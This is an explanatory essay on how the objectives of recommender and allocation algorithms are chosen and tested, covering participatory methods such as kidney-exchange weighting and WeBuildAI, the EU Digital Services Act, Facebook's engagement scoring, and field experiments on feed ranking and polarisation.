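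Suppose a father has a 20% chance of getting a job at firm A, an equally qualified mother has a 10% chance because the firm discriminates, and both have a 15% chance at firm B. If they like the two jobs equally, the best advice is A for him and B for her. This spares her a likely rejection from firm A. But if every mother gets the same advice, firm A never has to turn one away, and the next model is trained on records in which mothers hardly ever work there.

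Sending her to A anyway would make her waste applications because of the firm's discrimination. The service could instead tell her that she is qualified for both jobs and that her predicted chance at A is lower than it should be, and let her decide. It could also take the evidence to the firm or a regulator, which would put the burden on the employer.

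## Letting users and affected groups set the objective

A job seeker can ignore a recommendation, but she usually has no say in how the service ranks vacancies. In most of the systems described so far, an engineer, an economist or an official chose the objective. Li's informed neutrality gives the people affected a part in weighing the competing values, but leaves open how thousands of people who disagree could do this. Researchers and legislators have tried several methods, which require very different amounts of time from participants.

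| Method | What it asks of people | What somebody else still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons | Choose between two imaginary cases, many times over | Which facts the cases include, and what to do with the answers |
| Models that vote | Train a model of their own judgement, which then votes for them | Who gets a model, and how many votes it has |
| Deliberation | Meet, hear evidence and argue about the rule | Who attends, and whether the result binds anyone |
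| User controls | Adjust their own feed | Which controls exist, and what happens to people who never touch them |
| Law | Elect the legislators | How each company complies |

### Choosing between two kidney patients

Kidney exchanges favour some patients over others, using weights that a committee usually sets. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to get these weights from the public instead.

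The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised the first figure. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Having dependants came up much less often, and they kept only the top three.

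Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every participant saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the kidney in each.

To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score p so that

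chance that someone picks i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6% | 0.003 |

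The model predicts, for example, that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, since 1/(1 + 0.236) is about 0.81. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake, so a score four times as high doesn't mean that a transplant for the first patient matters four times as much. If 99 people in 100 thought one patient had a very slightly stronger claim than another, the model would score them 99 to 1.

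Participants also never had to choose between helping two patients and helping three, so their answers can't show how many transplants a favoured patient is worth. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. The software first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange, then picks the way of reaching that number whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose a patient-donor pair can swap with either a 30-year-old and their donor or a 70-year-old and theirs, and the two patients are otherwise alike. The 30-year-old gets the kidney unless choosing the 70-year-old would allow one more transplant.

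In simulations of five years of matching, breaking ties made a large difference to which patients got matches. Ordinary software matched about 62% of patients of every type. With the tie-break, the overall rate hardly changed, but patients at the top of the table got matches nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, because the others usually got a match either way. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order.

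The table also shows that participants preferred a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker without it, a judgement that an exchange might hesitate to act on. Participants may have thought that heavy drinkers would benefit less from a kidney, which is a medical question that doctors could answer. Or they may have blamed heavy drinkers for their illness, in which case the exchange has to decide whether blame should affect treatment. Their choices don't show which reason they had. Freedman and colleagues wanted to show that the method could work and don't recommend using these weights on real patients. They think a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff, and give whoever makes the judgements expert advice, for example on a patient's prognosis.

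### Asking the same people again

Designers who rely on a survey like this assume that people would give the same answers next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in two studies, of 30 and 82 people, by repeating the same kidney-allocation choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They hid the repeated cases among dozens of others and changed the order of the details.

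Participants almost never changed their answers in cases where nearly everyone agreed. In cases where they disagreed with each other, they departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In one such case, they chose whether to give a kidney to a patient who would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, or to one who would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight, dependants and how much they could work afterwards. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient, and participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. Random answers would match the more common one about 59% of the time over twenty repeats, so participants were far from random, but their answers were unstable enough to matter to a patient.

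Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals, whose random changes of mind could largely cancel out in a big survey, but not if something like a news story moved many people in the same direction. In another of the repeated cases, the answers split 53% to 47%, so a modest shift would have reversed the result. The tie-breaking rule is particularly sensitive to such shifts because it uses only the order of the patients, and a small shift can swap two patients ranked next to each other.

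People changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult. This suggests that some of them had no settled view and formed one only when asked. A designer could give people more time and show them what their answers imply.

### Models that vote on food deliveries

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes more than a hundred times a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share food more fairly. The software had to balance need against distance, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas and volunteers may have to drive further to reach poorer neighbourhoods.

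In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design that software. They started with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions.

Participants first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty, income, access to fresh food, number of clients and recent donations. A machine-learning model estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. Many then made more comparisons. Everyone who stayed in the study saw where the machine-learning model and their own rules disagreed, and chose between the two without knowing which was which. Ten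 chose the model trained on their comparisons, and five chose their own rules.

This gave people a chance to notice their inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing his rules that size shouldn't count. But the two exercises could also bring out different values in the same person. A staff member stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules and travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model that stressed travel time. Another participant chose his own rules, which predicted 76% of his choices, over a model that predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should come from principles. Both exercises partly shape the views they are meant to measure, so whoever picks the exercise has some influence over the result.

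For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Participants thought that some groups should count for more, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In this invented example, each group's members all agree:

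| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Recipients | 24 | Shelter | Youth club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Youth club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |

The pantry wins with 122 points to the shelter's 116. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win 125 to 100. Three staff members shared 46 votes and six donors shared 11, so one staff member's model counted more than eight times as much as one donor's. Participants gave staff more weight mainly because staff knew the whole operation, and even the donors gave donors little weight. But only people who were already taking part decided how much each group's votes should count.

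Lee and colleagues tested the finished system on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Typical poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Typical distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

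The models did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, so the conflict that everyone had worried about didn't appear. This is probably because the dispatchers hadn't been trading fairness for distance, but tended to pick organisations they remembered. Much of the gain may therefore come from using software that considers every organisation each time. Choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality even further, to 32. Lee and colleagues compared their system with dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a simple formula written by one employee. So their results show that a participatory design can work well, but not how much the participation contributed.

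The benefits for the people who took part are clearer. They said the process made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it, and several became more sympathetic to the charity after trying to make its decisions themselves. Staff discovered that they disagreed about which organisations to favour, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than staff had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the things she cared about most, such as poverty.

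The clients who eat the food had no models, although an employee of an animal shelter did. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them for privacy reasons, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Knowing how deliveries work helps in judging driving times, but a client can say that the pantry runs out by Thursday without knowing this. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more widely.

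### When none of the options is good

Asking people to rank options can also hide what they want most. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) uses the case of San Francisco's schools to question three assumptions behind these methods: that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that those preferences capture everything they need, and that adding them up shows what is best for the group.

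The city's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities for a good education. Families can't express that by ranking existing schools, and a district could give every family its first choice and still have the same weak schools. Collecting the rankings then looks like consulting everyone, although the families who most need something new have had the least chance to say so.

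Making lists can also make people more attached to their preferences. Parents who had struggled to rank the schools often defended the result as the best reflection of their child's interests, although they had relied heavily on what other parents told them. Robertson and Salehi warn that this makes compromise harder.

This is a strong objection to treating ranked lists as the public's only say in education, but a weaker one to using them to assign places. The district has to place children next autumn in the schools it already has, and ignoring families' rankings wouldn't give it better schools. Robertson and Salehi agree that preferences are a useful signal, and that collecting them can build trust where people have roughly equal power. They want to add other ways for families to be heard, such as helping decide whether siblings or neighbours should get priority. Families could also deliberate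 in public, with support for needs such as childcare and transport.

Deliberation lets people propose options that nobody had listed and change their minds in response to evidence. In 2014 a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, showed San Francisco officials simulations in which a proposed priority for local children made access to education less equal, and they rejected the proposal. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have similar tools. But meetings take time, and the people with the most time are often those who already know how to use the system to their advantage. A group's conclusion can also depend heavily on which consequences have been explained to it. Boston's task force recommended top trading cycles in 2004, but after further discussion of traded priorities the city chose deferred acceptance in 2005.

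A 2023 survey of this research by Michael Feffer and colleagues draws a related distinction between eliciting people's preferences and letting them participate. The 289 people who compared kidney patients supplied data, but if they thought drinking shouldn't count, they could only try to ignore it in their answers. The food charity's participants had more control because they picked their own models and discussed how votes should work, but the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. A useful test is whether the people consulted could have changed the question or stopped the project.

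### Stating a preference about the whole distribution

People can also have views about how a system treats everyone, and a form that covers only what they want for themselves will miss these. Finocchiaro, Abebe and Shirali, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study what happens when participants can report how much they dislike inequality as well as how much they value the goods. In their model, a designer divides goods among people and would normally maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. They replace each person's welfare with a formula from behavioural economics that gives a lower value when others have more than that person, and also when others have less.

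Suppose ten hours of tutoring are each worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Bo. Whoever is behind loses half the gap between them, and whoever is ahead loses a quarter of it.

| | Ann's tutoring | Bo's tutoring | Ordinary sum | Sum after losses from inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets all ten hours | 30 | 0 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Ann gets four, Bo gets six | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

A designer who never asked about inequality would give Ann all the hours. Asking would lead the designer to split them four to six, which raises welfare on the fuller measure from 7.5 to 24 but lowers the ordinary sum by a fifth.

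Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that the gains from asking can be large in general. They also prove that the share of the ordinary sum the designer gives up can grow at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, and doesn't increase with the number of people. A designer who listens to a large group that only mildly dislikes inequality therefore gives up at most a small share of that sum.

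Bo has a reason to exaggerate his dislike of inequality, and Finocchiaro and colleagues discuss how a designer might get honest answers. A moral problem would remain even if everyone were honest. If Ann and Bo both said they didn't mind inequality, Bo would get nothing. People who have had little all their lives may have learned not to mind, and it would be perverse to give them less for that reason. A designer can treat these answers as evidence of how much inequality hurts people, but a person's claim to a fair share shouldn't depend on how much they resent going without it.

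### Controls in the user's hands

A feed can avoid some of these problems of adding people up, since each user can have a different one. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built controls that let X users weight Schwartz's nineteen values directly. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user moves a slider for each value between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

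score = sum of (weight on each value × strength of that value in the post)

Someone who gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5 would give 6 points to a post that strongly expresses caring and nothing else. A post about a rich employer's generosity, scored 4 for caring and 5 for wealth, would get 1.5. On posts that people had also labelled, the model's labels were on average slightly closer to the group's consensus than a single person's.

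Controls give users little power if they can't tell that their settings have changed anything, so the researchers ran two experiments to test whether users notice the difference. In the first, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one in X's order, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 90% for caring but no better than chance for not upsetting others.

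In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out their own feed. Some could adjust only one slider, others up to five, and others all nineteen.

| | Picked the right feed | Share who could really tell, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| One slider moved | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one moved | 61.5% | 23% |

The estimates in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that people either recognise the feed or guess with a 50% chance of being right. Recognition dropped when people moved a second slider, then levelled off. The overall trend across the number of sliders wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers made the comparison in the table only after looking at the data, so the drop needs confirming. Designers still have reason for caution, because although more sliders let people describe themselves more accurately, most of those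 who used several couldn't see the difference this made. Some people complained about being limited to a few sliders, while others who had all nineteen found the choice overwhelming.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people recognised their feeds, but someone can recognise a feed without being better off for it. The sliders also can't express a wish that depends on context, such as wanting to see more about caring, but only in political posts. And they change the objective only for people who use them, so the company is still responsible for choosing the default carefully for everyone else.

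### When the harm falls on somebody else

Suppose a neighbourhood app lets people choose how much drama they see, and a false rumour spreads that a café has rats. Readers who turned drama up enjoy the rumour. The café's owner can turn drama down, but that only hides the rumour from her, not from her customers. She can't protect herself by changing her own settings, and readers have no reason to change theirs for her sake.

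Individual control is a good remedy when a bad setting mainly harms the person who chose it. If the nurse who watches kitchen videos sets her feed to show more of them, the lost sleep is mostly hers. When the harm falls on others, as with the rumour, somebody has to set a rule for everyone's feed, for instance by holding back unverified accusations against named businesses. The same goes for falsehoods about vaccines, which can endanger people who never use the app, and for job sites, where applicants could all choose to see the most popular vacancies first and then crowd the same employers.

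This argument needs a limit, because almost everything people read affects somebody else, and a rule that protected everyone from every loss would suppress a lot of honest criticism. An accurate report of rats in the kitchen would drive away just as many of the owner's customers, but she would have no right to have it hidden. The rumour justifies overriding the readers' settings because it wrongs her: it is a falsehood that damages her livelihood. A threat or the publication of a private address would also wrong its victim.

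Giving users control over their recommendations can also be the wrong remedy for harm to them. A fourteen-year-old who watches one video after another about hating her body may be especially unlikely to look for a setting that changes what she sees, and it would be unreasonable to blame her for the harm because the app had one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines individual control with rules for everyone. All but small online platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. This includes the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone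 will like or do. A chronological feed of accounts the user follows would qualify.

These rules help users but give them little say over the objective. A platform can disclose that replies matter more than likes without saying how much more, and a user who turns profiling off gets a different ranking that the company also designed.

Other duties cover harms that no user's settings could fix. The largest platforms must regularly assess the systemic risks that their design creates, including risks to children, public health, elections and fundamental rights, and must reduce them. Article 34 of the Act requires the assessment to be diligent, and Article 35 requires the measures to reduce risks to be reasonable, proportionate and effective (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

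The European Commission, which enforces these duties, turned to the design of feeds in 2026. In February it issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In July it issued more on the protection of minors. It also found that month that Instagram and Facebook broke the Act through similar design features, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

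On 6 November the European Commission objected to how TikTok ranks videos. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. One official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model".

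The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Other recent cases have less to do with the choice of objective. The Commission accepted commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and on 3 December it issued preliminary findings against the company over scam advertisements.

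Even a final decision against TikTok might not change its feed's objective. The Act requires a platform to deal with the risks its system creates, and TikTok might satisfy it by limiting how many videos about sadness appear in a row while still ranking everything else by predicted engagement. This restraint has some merit, since some people find comfort in videos about depression, and a government that could dictate which values a feed promotes could use that power to promote its own. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise the same worry about their value rankings.

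The law also relies on each company to make the first assessment of its own product's harms. Martin reports that TikTok identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but, according to investigators, didn't analyse them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) makes a similar complaint about scam advertisements, a risk that remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports.

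## Testing whether the objective does what it was chosen to do

When Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed in January 2018, it did much of what a careful designer should do. Its stated aim was to improve users' well-being by showing them more from friends and family and less professional video. It cited research suggesting that watching passively was worse for people than interacting with each other. It also surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to an internal document quoted by KVIA, a Texas television station. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site. But later that year, Facebook's own data scientists were finding that many users thought their feeds had got worse, and staff were warning that the platform was becoming angrier.

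### What Facebook's points rewarded

Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked documents to report how the company scored them:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

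Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 200 likes and five long comments would earn 350 points. A post that started an argument, with 20 likes and 40 long comments, would earn 1,220.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn. His company's post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, but Facebook's researchers heard much the same from politicians. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish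 parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Outside data only partly support these accounts. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post report, describes an analysis of Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, a founder of a social media analytics firm. Negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. But one of the two main parties had turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the other became more positive on its main page after 2018. The evidence that the feed rewarded negative posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that parties responded by writing more of them.

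The change had some good effects. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. Facebook also had a motive that it had publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining, and the change slowed the fall in comments. But the new formula favoured reshared posts, and internal researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among them.

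Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company removed it for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if that meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the metric Facebook used to rank posts. Facebook had adopted this metric as a means to well-being, but was now rejecting a fix because it would lower the metric.

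According to Nieman Lab (2021), a Facebook employee had asked whether weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes would favour controversial posts. It did, and in 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. When Facebook finally cut the weight on the angry emoji to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

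### Why a good measure goes bad

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Suppose a user could see any of 100 posts. For 95 of them, the number of comments, from 0 to 20, exactly matches how much the conversation is worth to the people in it. The other five are quarrels, which get 50 comments each and are worth nothing to anyone. Comments are an accurate measure for 95% of the posts, but a feed that picks the five posts with the most comments will show only quarrels.

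In this example, the ranking selects the cases where the measure is wrong, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Publishers can then make things worse by producing more quarrels once they notice that quarrels succeed. A trial before launch could catch the first problem, because the five quarrels already exist. A trial on a small share of users would probably miss the second, because publishers have little reason to change their posts for a ranking that few people see.

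Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), show how much damage the ranking can do even if publishers never adapt. In their model, each news item carries a signal about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Most items are close to the truth, and some are far from it on either side. People mostly click on items from their own side, and may then "highlight" an item by liking or sharing it. A click earns the item 1 point and a highlight earns it η more. Items with more points appear higher up, where more people click on them. In the long run, the clicks on items with position y are roughly proportional to

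(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is how readily readers highlight them. The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more, which fits earlier data on political news on Facebook.

Suppose 80% of items are moderate, with h equal to 0.05, and 20% are extreme, with h equal to 0.3.

| Weight on highlights (η) | Clicks on moderate items | Clicks on extreme items |
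|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 44% | 56% |

In the simulation by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The distance between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement rose too, so a company that measured only engagement would think the change had worked.

If people with moderate views highlight as readily as everyone else, a higher η instead reduces misinformation and polarisation, and engagement still rises. Germano and colleagues cite research on over 10 million Facebook users in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the serious news, but not of the sport or entertainment. The same weight could therefore do harm in election coverage without doing any in football coverage.

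They suggest taxing the platform for each highlight, which would give it a reason to choose a lower η. The tax could be higher for politics than for entertainment, though somebody would then have to decide which posts are political.

They also compared surveys from Italy and the United States before and after Facebook's 2018 change. People who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, moved towards the extremes and became more hostile to opponents, relative to people who didn't. This fits the model, but the comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption is hard to check, and an experiment that randomly assigns people to feeds doesn't need it.

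### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose three through a peer-reviewed competition and picked the other two themselves. Participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds before they appeared, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission.

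The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much better people feel about their own party than the other. The index of affective polarisation combined how warmly people rated each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Down, not significant |
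| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Down, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Down, not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |
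| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers analysed the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, out of 17,095 who installed it. Only 3,739 completed the last survey, though dropout rates didn't differ detectably between the groups.

The combined effect narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the rankings reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. But part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. If someone rates her own party 75 and the other 25, the gap falls from 50 to 48.5 whether she warms to the other party by 1.5 points or cools towards her own by 1.5, though few people would consider those equally good.

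General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They also found no significant effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarisation also made the feed less pleasant. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience. It therefore looks like the best of the five, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking was better than another.

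Such a small effect could be due to chance. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result passed the usual 5% significance threshold. If the rankings had no effect, about one outcome would pass that threshold by chance in every two studies that each tested ten outcomes. But the researchers had named polarisation as an outcome in advance, and all five estimates were in the same direction.

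### Whether helping society must cost the platform

If a platform is already on the frontier between social good and profit, any change that helps society must reduce its profit. The Facebook result is consistent with this, since people became less polarised and spent less time there. But time spent on X went up, and Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the frontier.

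That conclusion is probably right, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The surveys measured each person's polarisation, not each platform's contribution to it. Someone who used both Facebook and X might have become less polarised because of the changes on Facebook and spent longer on X for an unrelated reason. Time is also only a proxy for profit, and people may scroll for longer because the posts they want are harder to find. Facebook's angry emoji provides clearer evidence, because the company changed one weight on one platform and misinformation fell without any loss of activity.

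The experiment also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or show what would happen if everyone got a new ranking. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts that the effects would grow if a platform adopted a new ranking, because it would reach phones, less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and journalists and politicians would adapt to the new incentives.

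The first two reasons are persuasive, but the third could work in either direction. Facebook also expected a better ranking to encourage better behaviour, but writers adapt to what the software detects, which may not be what its designers intended. The Challenge team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" from two of its rankings because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, politicians would have had a reason to write at greater length rather than with more nuance.

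### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. They replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or reduced content from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation. Later experiments have found effects, but they made different changes, studied different people, and measured different outcomes.

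In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. They then moved those posts up or down in participants' feeds for a week. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports the results for the 1,256 participants. Reducing exposure to these posts by 91% made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, while increasing it by 23% made them 2.5 points colder.

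These numbers are larger than the Challenge's 1.5, and the real difference is greater than it appears because they measure only warmth towards the other party. People in the Piccardi experiment also received a stronger treatment, since the researchers asked them to use X every day and excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. A chronological feed is a much less targeted change, because it removes some hostile posts but keeps those from accounts the user follows.

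It also matters whether researchers switch an algorithm on or off. The seven-week X experiment described earlier changed users' views only when researchers switched the algorithm on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is because people tend to keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, even after it is switched off. About three-quarters of the 4,965 participants were already using the algorithmic feed, so switching it off may have come too late to undo its effects. Among the rest, switching it on made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Meta's test of a chronological feed only switched an algorithm off, so it could have found no effect even if the algorithm had changed users' views years before.

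Yet Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction. In its account of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that people may change their opinions on current issues faster than their feelings about the parties. A reviewer who measured only polarisation would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

A trial on Bluesky, a smaller social network, showed a similar pattern. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers built three feeds and assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed ranked by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed limited the reach of the most extreme and prolific users.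 Its users saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed, judged more accurately how others felt about toxic posts, and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. But the engagement feed had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, according to notes on the published paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026).

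In one trial, hiding toxic posts surprisingly worsened users' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, gave some of the 664 participants an extension that hid rude and hostile posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, their symptoms of anxiety and depression had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and people became lonelier. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so disruption to the feed alone does not explain the harm.

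Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that hostile posts often come from people the user cares about, so hiding those posts cuts her off from what her friends are arguing about. The harm from hiding them was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look.

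The trial is small, and its result conflicts with the Challenge, which found no effect on well-being. But moving a post down is a milder change than hiding it, and the Challenge asked general questions about mood and energy, while this trial used clinical scales. It is premature to conclude that toxic posts are good for people, but we can't assume that a feed with less abuse must make its readers happier.

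All of these trials changed the feeds of a tiny share of each platform's users, so none could measure how publishers and politicians would respond to a change for everyone. Germano and colleagues' survey comparison could, in principle, capture that response, which may be why it shows an effect where Meta's trials did not, but it is also the study most open to other explanations. Together, the experiments suggest that reducing particular kinds of hostile content can slightly improve how people feel about their opponents, at least while the reduction lasts, and that broad changes to a feed often don't.

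### Whether a feed should aim to change political attitudes

Even if a ranking reliably made people less polarised, a company might have no right to use it. Participants in these experiments agreed to take part, but most users of a platform have never agreed to let it change how they feel about a political party. Some hostility is also deserved. If a party tries to overturn an election, a feed that makes voters feel warmer towards it misleads them.

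Facebook employees argued about this when they saw evidence that extreme political parties provoked more emotional responses. One was uncomfortable judging some legal parties less worthy of distribution than others. Another agreed that Facebook shouldn't judge parties, but thought it should question which kinds of messages its own algorithm was amplifying.

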